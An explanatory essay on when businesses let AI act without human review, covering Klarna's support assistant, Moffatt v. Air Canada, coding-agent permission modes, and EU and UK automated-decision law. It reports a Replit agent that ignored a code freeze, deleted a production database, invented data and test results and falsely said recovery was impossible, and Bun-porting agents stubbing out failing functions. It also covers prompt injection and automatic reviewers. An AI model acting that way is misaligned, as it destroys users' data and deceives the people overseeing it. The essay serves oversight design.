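The best-known study of the copilot design is *Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 working paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It covers 5,179 agents who gave technical support to businesses. The AI suggested replies during a chat, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the tool raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by about 14%.

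Novice and less-skilled agents resolved 34% more issues per hour with the tool, while the most skilled and experienced agents gained little. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) also reports this contrast. The likely reason is that the AI passed on the habits of good agents, which the experts already had.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a later field experiment with support agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. With AI help, agents identified the customer's problem sooner, finished chats faster and got better ratings. But the researchers detected no fall in the number of customers who contacted support again, and the tool seemed to disrupt the routines of the best agents. Customers evidently can rate a quick, well-written chat highly even if it is no more likely to solve their problem.

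A copilot can also carry out the steps of a task after a human makes the decision. L'Oréal advisers used to spend ten minutes going through about 15 screens to give a customer a discount code. They still decide who gets a discount, but now they type a request and the AI does the rest. *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that handling time fell 64% overall.

None of these studies shows how well the AI would have done alone, so they can't show whether the agent's check was worthwhile. The 34% gain suggests that it may not be when the agent is a beginner. If the AI answers common questions about as well as a good agent does, a beginner who reads each answer first may delay the reply without improving it much.

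### What Klarna measured

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched an assistant built with OpenAI. It replies to customers without an employee reading the answer. It handles balances, payment schedules, cancellations, disputes and wrong invoices. Chain Store Age reported at the launch that customers could still choose to talk to a person.

Klarna's AI assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. People handled the other million or more, so this was selective automation on a very large scale. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the company's announcement, which made the following claims.

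| Measure | Klarna's claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under 2 minutes, down from 11 | Whether the chats were equally difficult |
| Repeat contacts | 25% fewer | How many customers gave up or believed a wrong answer |
| Satisfaction | Level with human agents | How the AI would score on the chats people handled |
| Labour | The work of 700 full-time agents | How Klarna calculated it |

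Klarna didn't publish an error rate. It presented the fall in repeat contacts as a sign of accuracy, but a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to write again. The satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret, because human agents presumably handled more of the disputes and angry customers.

Dividing 2.3 million chats among 700 agents gives each about 3,300 a month, which would take 600 hours at 11 minutes per chat. Either agents had been handling about four chats at once, or the 11 minutes included time the customer spent waiting. The 700-agent figure also sounds larger than it is. If all 5,179 agents in the economists' study had used the copilot and become 14% more productive, the gain would have equalled about 725 extra agents.

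Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement from the assistant. Klarna's later filing for its stock market listing makes it hard to tell how much of that it achieved. The newsletter Fintech Takes notes that the company's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and then by a smaller amount, to $203 million, in 2024. The assistant may still have made the second fall possible, since savings of this kind usually get harder to find.

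Klarna also cut its full-time staff from 5,527 to 3,422 in those two years and attributed the cut partly to AI, according to Banking Dive. The jobs it cut weren't mainly in customer service, though, because Klarna outsourced much of that work.

### The return to hiring people

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He announced that Klarna would recruit staff so that customers could always talk to a person.

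Klarna does not appear to have given up on its autopilot. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a reprint of the Bloomberg story, reports that the pilot had two agents. Klarna hoped that such recruits would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it outsourced, not the AI. Siemiatkowski still expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company remained "AI-first". *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that a month later Siemiatkowski presented human service as something for VIPs.

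Klarna released no figures to show what had got worse. The first month's scores may not have reflected a problem that already existed, or quality may have dropped later. Siemiatkowski may also have been talking partly about the outsourced human service, since Klarna had expanded both outsourcing and AI in the same period. Nobody outside the company can tell without error rates from 2024 and 2025.

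The assistant kept growing, and in November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In February 2026 Klarna reported that revenue had doubled since late 2022 while its headcount had fallen by 49%. These figures measure cost and output, which a company can improve even as its answers get worse. In Klarna's *KLAR Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Siemiatkowski set out three priorities for the rest of the year. Customer service wasn't among them, which suggests that the company regarded the arrangement as settled.

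No independent study seems to have measured the accuracy of a fully automated service desk, at Klarna or elsewhere. The best evidence that the design works is that Klarna, which can see its own complaints and costs, has kept it for almost three years. This is reasonable evidence that the assistant covers its cost, but much weaker evidence about how well it serves customers.

Klarna is now extending the design to actions with more at stake. On 17 November 2026 it announced an assistant that can shop, make bookings and arrange returns. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) promises that it "buys it for you" and that customers don't pay until the product arrives. An unwanted purchase is worse than a wrong answer, but the delayed payment gives the customer time to notice it. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that Klarna has opened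 the service to only a small group of users, which also limits the number of early mistakes.

### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot's answer was that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the same answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

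Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the discount six days later. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February 2023, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept, and the dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. The facts come from its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), and the amounts are in Canadian dollars.

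Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

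The claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*. To win, a customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada's best defense was the link to the correct policy. Rivers rejected it because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another, or to know which part to trust. The airline also relied on its contract terms but didn't supply a copy of them.

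Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. People also make small errors that nobody catches. The decision contains two $10 addition mistakes, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.

The decision has limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today notes, it didn't come from a court. The law firm McMillan adds, in *A Word of Caution*, that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI, but Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. A company that lets an AI answer customers without human review should expect to be held responsible for what the AI tells them.

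A cheap error can bind the company because the customer acts on it. Nothing in the case suggests that the chatbot could issue refunds. It only had to describe one, so a spending limit would have made no difference. The airline's loss was small because it involved one customer and two tickets. If 1,000 people had relied on the same sentence and lost the same amount, the airline would have owed them about $650,000.

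### A million conversations

Suppose a company's AI handles a million conversations a year and gets 2% of them wrong, or 20,000. These errors might cost $5 each, or 1% of them might cost $2,000 each, perhaps because the AI promised a refund or told a customer that a debt was settled.

| | Every error costs $5 | 1% of errors cost $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 20,000, costing $100,000 | 19,800, costing $99,000 |
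| Serious errors | None | 200, costing $400,000 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $499,000 |
| Cost per conversation | 10 cents | 50 cents |

By the general cost formula, even a reviewer who catches every error and makes none must cost less than the amount in the last row. At $20 an hour, 10 cents covers 18 seconds of work and 50 cents covers 90 seconds. If the reviewer catches only 60% of the errors, those times drop to 11 and 54 seconds. Few people could read a customer's question, look up the answer and check the AI's reply in 11 seconds, so in the first version the company should accept the 20,000 errors and apologise for them.

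The second version has the same error rate as the first, but its errors cost five times as much, and 200 conversations account for 80% of that cost. Reviewing every conversation would still be wasteful. But suppose all 200 serious errors occur among the 20,000 conversations about refunds, debts and cancellations. Reviewing only those, at $4 each, would cost $80,000. If the review caught 60% of the serious errors, it would prevent $240,000 in losses, as long as the reviewers' own mistakes cost little.

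A mediocre error rate can therefore be acceptable when each error does little harm. This supports weighing the three tests against each other rather than requiring a system to pass every one. But the company has to know that the errors do little harm, and a small trial would probably miss the rare serious ones, as it would with the invoices.

The $5 is also the company's figure, and the customer's loss may be larger. If an AI gives someone the wrong due date, the customer may have to pay a late fee. That fee is income for the lender, so a lender that counted only its own gains and losses would record the mistake as a small gain. Consumer fees, mainly for late payment, made up 16% of Klarna's transaction and service revenue in 2024, according to Fintech Takes, though nobody has shown that Klarna's assistant causes such fees.

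### Keeping errors cheap

The impact of an error in customer service is low partly because companies can limit it. The simplest way is to cap the refund an AI can issue without a person's approval. With a $50 cap, a single wrong refund that no one reviewed costs at most $50. The company also needs a cap on the daily total, because someone who finds a way to trick the AI into a $50 refund may try it 10,000 times.

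A cap on payments doesn't stop the AI from making promises that bind the company, as Moffatt's case shows. For questions about refunds, fees and legal rights, a company can have the AI display wording an employee has approved instead of composing an answer. This makes the chat less fluent, but it leaves fewer sentences that can bind the company, and someone can check them all.

Mistakes also do less damage when the company can reverse the AI's actions. Wrongly pausing an invoice during a dispute does less harm than wrongly canceling the debt, and a company that waits until the next day to release a refund can stop a mistaken one overnight. In both cases, somebody has to notice the mistake in time.

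Often that somebody is the customer, who then needs an easy way to reach a person. Companies have a reason to make this hard, since each escalation costs them money and a customer who gives up may make the repeat-contact figures look better. Waiting times and abandoned requests for a person are therefore worth reporting alongside the satisfaction score.

Even when customers can easily reach an employee, errors can go unnoticed. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada on the day of the chat and asked an employee how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against claiming it after travel, and Moffatt had no reason to ask about it. An employee who could see the chat would have been much more likely to spot the error.

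Sampling finds some of the errors that customers don't report. In the example of a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate the 2% error rate to within 0.3 percentage points. It would contain about 200 errors, but only about two serious ones. A sample of 1,000 from the refund, debt and cancellation chats would contain about ten serious errors. Chats also leave a written record, so once a reviewer finds a false sentence, the company can search for every customer who received it and correct the mistake. That would be difficult with telephone calls.

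### Keeping people who can take over

A company's AI may go down because the supplier has an outage, or the company may have to switch it off because it has started giving wrong answers about a new fee. The remaining staff then have to handle all the chats. If the AI was handling two-thirds of them, the staff now have three times as many as before. At 90% they have ten times as many, and at 95% twenty times.

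Klarna depended on its AI less than the AI's two-thirds share of chats suggests. The AI did the work of 853 agents, while outside firms supplied a few thousand. If they supplied 3,000, taking back the AI's share would have added about 28% to those agents' work. For the increase to be that small, the chats left to people must have taken much longer than the AI's, or the agents must also have been answering phones and email. Siemiatkowski described his new recruits as working from home in "an Uber type of setup". A company could call on such people quickly in an emergency, but someone who logs in only twice a month may not know the current refund rules.

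In *When Not to Automate* (2026), Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, who work at an AI laboratory of the bank Santander, propose that companies score this risk before they automate a role. Their resilience score reflects whether people could do the work by hand, how long the company could manage without it, how well the system detects new kinds of threat, and how many other systems depend on it. A role that scores 0.70 or more stays with a person.

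The weights come from the laboratory's own staff and the examples are invented, so this is a proposal rather than evidence. In one example, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback still passes the resilience test, scoring 0.61, because better marks elsewhere make up for it. A service desk would do better to ask directly whether it could handle its urgent cases tomorrow without the AI.

The same paper warns about *automation debt*, which builds up when a company automates one harmless step after another until few people can run the whole process. It proposes a warning when automated steps account for at least 80% of the working time, unless a regulator requires a person somewhere in the process. That exception is too generous, because requiring one person to sign off doesn't ensure that the company has enough trained people to answer its customers.

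Keeping staff is only useful if they stay good at the job, and the colonoscopy study raised the possibility that AI assistance erodes skill. The evidence from support work is more encouraging. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the AI tool was down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. If a company automates the ordinary chats, its agents no longer see those chats or the suggestions they could have learned from.

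A company can keep fewer reserve staff than it would need to replace the AI completely. It can decide in advance that blocked accounts and disputed debts come first and questions about delivery dates can wait. Until they are needed, the reserve staff can handle escalations and read the samples.

Human agents should also get some ordinary chats, chosen at random. If Klarna had sent them 2% of the conversations its AI assistant handled in its first month, they would have had 46,000 chats, about the work of 14 agents by the company's estimate. Those agents would have stayed in practice, and Klarna could have compared their results with the AI's on the same kind of chat.

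## Coding agents: approving each action or letting them run

A company can limit the refunds its customer service AI may issue because the AI needs only a few powers. A coding agent needs many more. It is a program, built on a language model, that does software work on a developer's computer. To fix a login error, for example, it searches the project's files, edits some, runs the tests, reads the results and tries again. It can usually run any command the developer could, so it can also delete files, install software from the internet, publish code or change a live website.

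An agent with powers this broad fails the scope test, but most of its individual actions are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's models, and estimates that only 0.8% were irreversible. The figure is rough because one of Anthropic's models classified the actions and the company couldn't see what its customers' systems did next. But if it is roughly right, a developer can let most actions run and review a few, so it makes sense to choose between copilot and autopilot for each kind of action.

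### The common settings

| Setting | What happens before an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | A person approves each edit or command | Dozens or hundreds of prompts a day |
| Approved list | Listed actions run, and the rest wait for a person | A broad entry can permit almost anything |
| Automatic review | A second AI blocks actions it judges dangerous | Users have little insight into its decisions |
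| Isolated copy | The agent runs freely in a copy cut off from other systems | Some work needs the internet or those other systems |
| No checks | Everything runs | Nothing stops a mistake |

Only the first setting is a copilot throughout. Using an approved list is selective automation, and the last three settings are autopilots unless the software escalates a case to a person. An isolated copy, or *sandbox*, confines the agent to a narrow operating domain that the computer enforces.

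Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most either interrupted the user often or relied on an automatic reviewer that gave the user little visibility or control. They also examined 21 proposed permission systems, none of which fully achieved all three qualities they looked for: little work for the user, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

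In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because the developer can inspect and undo the edits later. A separate model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting other systems. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals.

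### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. Such high approval rates could mean that the agent nearly always proposes something acceptable, or that people click "approve" without reading.

The approval rate can't show whether users review prompts carefully or approve them without reading. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous actions approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Most of the 3% that users reject may be harmless actions they didn't want.

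Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in an environment set up for an experiment. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Anthropic also ran its automatic reviewer on the same commands. The published totals imply these results.

| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it |
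|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic reviewer caught 89%. A person checking the commands the automatic reviewer had allowed would have caught only six of the 116 dangerous ones it missed, raising the share caught to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains that decline, but it can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed five commands in six. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared about a project that wasn't theirs. A developer protecting real work would probably do better. Anthropic also sells the product that did best in the comparison.

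The automatic reviewer's results on real cases are a little worse. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions during work at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that switching to automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems themselves.

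So the approval rate is probably high both because most prompts are harmless and because people have largely stopped reading them. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and each prompt took five seconds to review, a reviewer as inattentive as the testers would spend about ten hours reviewing for each dangerous action caught.

People are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. Plans are fewer and easier to read than strings of commands, but many rejections may only reflect a preference for another approach. Approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

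A company can test its own reviewers much as Anthropic did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect.

### How practice changes with experience

New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

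The experienced users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, as Google's commuters did in their self-driving cars. But unlike a driver, they can usually undo what the agent did. They also seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work. Their most common reason was to supply technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Data from outside Anthropic support the idea that people pay more attention to results than to permissions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users corrected the agent after about 46% of prompts. They interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it, and it asked for clarification in only about 3%. Anthropic had found the opposite, that the agent asked more often than people interrupted, so it isn't safe to assume that an agent will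 recognise when it needs help. Correcting the result also comes too late if the agent has permanently deleted something.

### Where published loops ask for approval

Some developers now write a *loop*, a reusable set of instructions that specifies what an agent should achieve, how to check its work and when to stop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) classified 50 loops from a public catalogue. Of these, 36% included human approval, mostly before actions that were destructive, affected live systems, spent money or reached outside the project.

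A person was the main check on the quality of the work in only one loop. The main check was a test or a fixed rule in 70% of loops and another model's assessment in 22%. The loops' writers therefore mostly rely on software to check quality and ask people to authorise particular actions. Aalto University's course makes a similar distinction between review and approval.

These figures describe the loops as people published them and don't measure what happened when they ran. Macedo alone classified the loops, and the catalogue isn't a random sample. The other 64% aren't necessarily unsafe, since a loop that only improves test coverage may never need to do anything dangerous. People also start 78% of the loops by hand, so someone is often nearby even when the instructions don't require approval.

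### Five properties of an action

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five properties for deciding how much autonomy an action should have:

- *Consequence*: how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- *Reversibility*: whether someone can undo it, and how quickly.
- *Time-criticality*: whether the decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- *Verifiability*: whether a check independent of the agent can show that the action was right.
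- *Adversarial exposure*: whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads or acts on.

The table applies them to three actions. A production database is the live one that a company's customers use.

| Property | Formatting a file | Updating a library | Deleting a production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Untidy code | Broken features or stolen passwords | The service stops and customers' data disappear |
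| Reversibility | Seconds, using the file's history | Easy before release, but nobody can undo a theft | Possible only with a working backup |
| Time-criticality | Low | Usually low, higher for a security fix | Low |
| Verifiability | High, because software can compare the versions | Tests find broken features but may miss malicious code | Low, because no test can show that the owner wanted it |
| Adversarial exposure | Low | High, because outsiders write the library | Depends on what the agent has read |
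| Suitable design | Autopilot | Autopilot in an isolated copy, then approval or a gradual release | A person does it |

Formatting code meets all of Ghanem's conditions for full autonomy, which are easy reversal, low consequence, a strong independent check and little exposure to attackers. Asking a person to approve it only gives them another prompt to review.

Updating a library, a package of code written by others, is the hardest of the three. Installing the update can run its code immediately, so the agent should first install it in an isolated copy of the system that contains no passwords or customer data. The agent can then run the tests and discard the copy if they fail. If they pass, the company can release the update to a few users first, with software that automatically restores the old version if errors rise. Without that gradual release, a person should approve the update before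 it goes live.

Under Ghanem's criteria, a person decides whether to delete the database, and the agent at most provides information. An approval prompt would technically satisfy that, but someone who has just approved 50 harmless prompts might approve this one too. It is safer not to give the agent permission to delete the database.

Reversibility is the most important property in Ghanem's scheme because an error that can be undone does less lasting harm. Together with consequence, it covers much of the impact test. Time-criticality helps explain why Microsoft and Bainbridge gave opposite advice about urgent tasks. An automatic response makes sense when it is reversible, such as blocking a suspicious connection for ten minutes, and much less sense when it is permanent.

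None of the three tests covers an agent's exposure to attackers. A web page or file can contain hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's, an attack called *prompt injection*. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, three Claude models with automatic review each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. Those attempts repeated only 72 scenarios, so by the 3/n rule the success rate across new scenarios could still be as high as about 4%. Nearly all the attacks also failed when the researchers turned the checks off, so most of the protection in this evaluation came from the models themselves.

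Ghanem argues for the scheme but does not test it in an experiment, and each organisation must decide what counts as "low" or "high". The scheme also rates actions one at a time, but several harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. An agent that reads a customer list and then posts to a public website may publish the list, even though each action is safe on its own. A company therefore has to limit what an agent can do across a whole session, for example by denying internet access to any agent that can read customer data.

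### Porting Bun without reading every line

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised it. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and recurring memory errors, some of which caused crashes. Rust's compiler prevents many such errors by rejecting the code that would cause them before it can run. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used.

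At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The finished change added about a million lines, which would take 2,500 hours to check at 400 lines an hour. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but much of his work was watching the agents and changing their instructions when they went wrong, such as when they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins.

The main replacement for line-by-line review was Bun's existing test suite. Each test gives Bun something to do and compares the result with the expected one. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, they made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on every supported system, and confirmed that the agents hadn't deleted or skipped any.

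The tests showed whether the new program behaved like the old one in the situations Bun's developers had thought to test. They missed 19 errors that the team has since found and fixed. One error cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Another broke a feature in the version people would install but not in the version used for debugging.

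Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code before it was saved, with instructions to find faults. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. They caught real errors, including some that would have corrupted memory, but copies of the same model may miss the same errors.

Ghanem expresses this problem as a formula. Let b be the chance that the writer makes a mistake on a given piece of work, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of all pieces that end up with an undetected mistake is

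average(b) × average(t) + covariance(b, t)

The covariance is positive if the pieces that are hard for the writer are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose half the pieces are easy, with b = 1% and t = 10%, and half are hard, with b = 19% and t = 50%. The averages are 10% for b and 30% for t, so independent failures would leave mistakes in 3% of the pieces. The true figure is 4.8%, because the writer and reviewer tend to fail on the same pieces.

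Using different models helps somewhat. Ghanem cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, who combined programs from five models by majority vote and got less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have produced. A test or compiler doesn't share the model's error patterns, so passing one is stronger evidence, but only for the faults it can detect. For example, about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections where the compiler's usual memory guarantees don't fully apply.

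The agents were autopilots for individual edits, but a person decided to adopt the result. After the merge, Bun first offered the new version as a preview and kept the old one available. Meanwhile, Anthropic had put the port into Claude Code in June. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined the copy on his own computer and found the unreleased version number and the names of 563 Rust files. His check supports the claim that the new code was in wide use, but it doesn't show that the code was free of errors.

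Few projects have a large test suite and a working original to compare against. An agent building a new product may write both the code and its tests, and if it misunderstands what the customer wants, both can be wrong in the same way.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. Yan and colleagues report that the user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The agent had earlier invented data and test results, and after the deletion it wrongly said the database could not be recovered.

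The user had declared a *code freeze*, a period when nobody may change the software. But this was only an instruction, and the agent could still alter the live data. A technical limit would have made the deletion fail whatever the agent decided.

A backup did exist, as Ghanem reports that the data was restored from a snapshot, a saved copy of the platform's state. The user seems to have lacked a restore procedure they knew about and could trust. A backup is much less useful in an emergency if the person who needs it believes the agent's statement that there isn't one. Its age also matters, because restoring it loses any orders placed since it was made.

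Replit's fixes addressed these gaps. It automatically separated development data from live data, improved the tools for restoring earlier versions, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. With the data separated, an agent that ignores its instructions damages only the development copy. Asking the user to approve each action would have been a weaker remedy, because the user would have had to notice the harmful one.

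### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that the risks to people grow as users give an agent more control. Safety concerned them most, because an agent's mistakes can kill people. They described a scale of autonomy that ends with agents able to write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They opposed building agents of that kind and favoured ones that leave people some control.

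One obvious reply is that this argument doesn't apply to bounded, reversible actions. An agent that formats files or tests a library in an isolated copy may write and run code all night without approval, as long as it stays within limits somebody set. Ghanem calls such limits an *action envelope*, and argues that agents should have more autonomy inside one when people would otherwise have to approve so many actions that they would stop checking. A person sets the limits beforehand, and someone checks a sample of the results later.

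Mitchell and her colleagues didn't propose the ban on all unsupervised action that this reply rebuts. Their objection still applies to an agent with general access to a company's live systems, even if its task sounds narrow, and to an agent whose limits exist only as instructions, as they did in the Replit case.

Mitchell and colleagues have since argued that effective human control would require developers to add deliberate pauses at important moments and employers to rotate reviewers and keep them in practice. They also warn that careless oversight can feed back into training. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, a thoughtless click may teach the model that a dangerous action was acceptable.

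Users also tend to loosen limits over time. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. The person the prompts interrupt has the strongest reason to remove them, so a company should have someone else decide what its agents may do to live systems.

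## Laws on which decisions a machine may take alone

A company can usually decide for itself how far to trust a coding agent. It has less freedom when software decides whether someone gets a loan, a job interview or an operation, because some laws restrict what a machine may decide about people. These restrictions mostly depend on how much the decision affects the person and how much of it the machine makes, which are versions of the impact and scope tests. The laws rarely set a maximum error rate.

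### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. In practice the right works as a ban, because an organisation can break the rule even if nobody complains.

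The ban has three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must then be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The exceptions therefore allow an autopilot with a right of appeal, but someone wrongly refused a loan has to notice the mistake and object before a person looks at the application.

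Health data have stronger protection, so a fully automated decision based on them needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Providing care, the usual legal ground on which hospitals handle such data, isn't enough. Certification of an AI that clears mammograms alone, such as Vara's, may therefore not be enough for a screening programme to use it that way. If a "normal" report counts as a decision that significantly affects a woman, which seems likely because it could miss a cancer, the programme would also need her consent or a suitable law.

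Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to escape the ban, an organisation could have someone approve every decision without reviewing it. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, which require that the involvement be more than a token gesture and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists several wrong assumptions about oversight, including that a system makes no automated decisions if a human supervises it and that human operators have the authority to decide.

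### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and delete the entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

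In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried that if only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency, wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

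Under the ruling, a company selling a prediction can't avoid Article 22 just by leaving the final decision to someone else. This matters well beyond credit, because many copilots produce a score that a person then acts on. The ruling didn't abolish credit scores, but left the German court to determine whether national law authorised them and included the necessary safeguards.

The Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. That rate would be a poor measure of how carefully the lender's staff review applications, just as the approval rate was for Claude Code's users. The Court was concerned with the effect on the applicant, who needs an explanation whether or not anyone read the application, so it didn't need to establish whether staff had read it.

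The finding also covered only refusals. A low score nearly always meant no loan, but the finding did not establish whether a high score nearly always meant a loan. Article 22 covers favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, although people seldom complain about favourable ones.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would clarify that the contract exception can apply even where a person could have made the decision, which would make it easier for a bank to automate loan decisions. In the summer of 2026, the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described the changes as still under negotiation.

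### Britain drops the general ban

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, an organisation there has generally been able to let a machine make a significant decision alone, even if none of the old article's three exceptions applies. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

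The Act largely keeps the old approach for health data and other sensitive information, such as data about ethnicity or religion. A British lender can now automate loan decisions much more freely than before, but a British clinic gains little.

The Act also addresses token reviewers by counting a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The definition matters a great deal, though less than in the EU. If a British lender's reviewer turns out to be a formality, the lender must provide the safeguards for automated decisions, whereas an EU lender in the same position may have had no right to make the decision that way.

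Whether the British approach protects people less well than a ban depends on how many use its safeguards. A ban protects even applicants who wouldn't know that a machine had made the decision, or wouldn't have time to object. A right to human intervention helps only those who ask for it, and only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the machine.

### What "narrow" means in the EU AI Act

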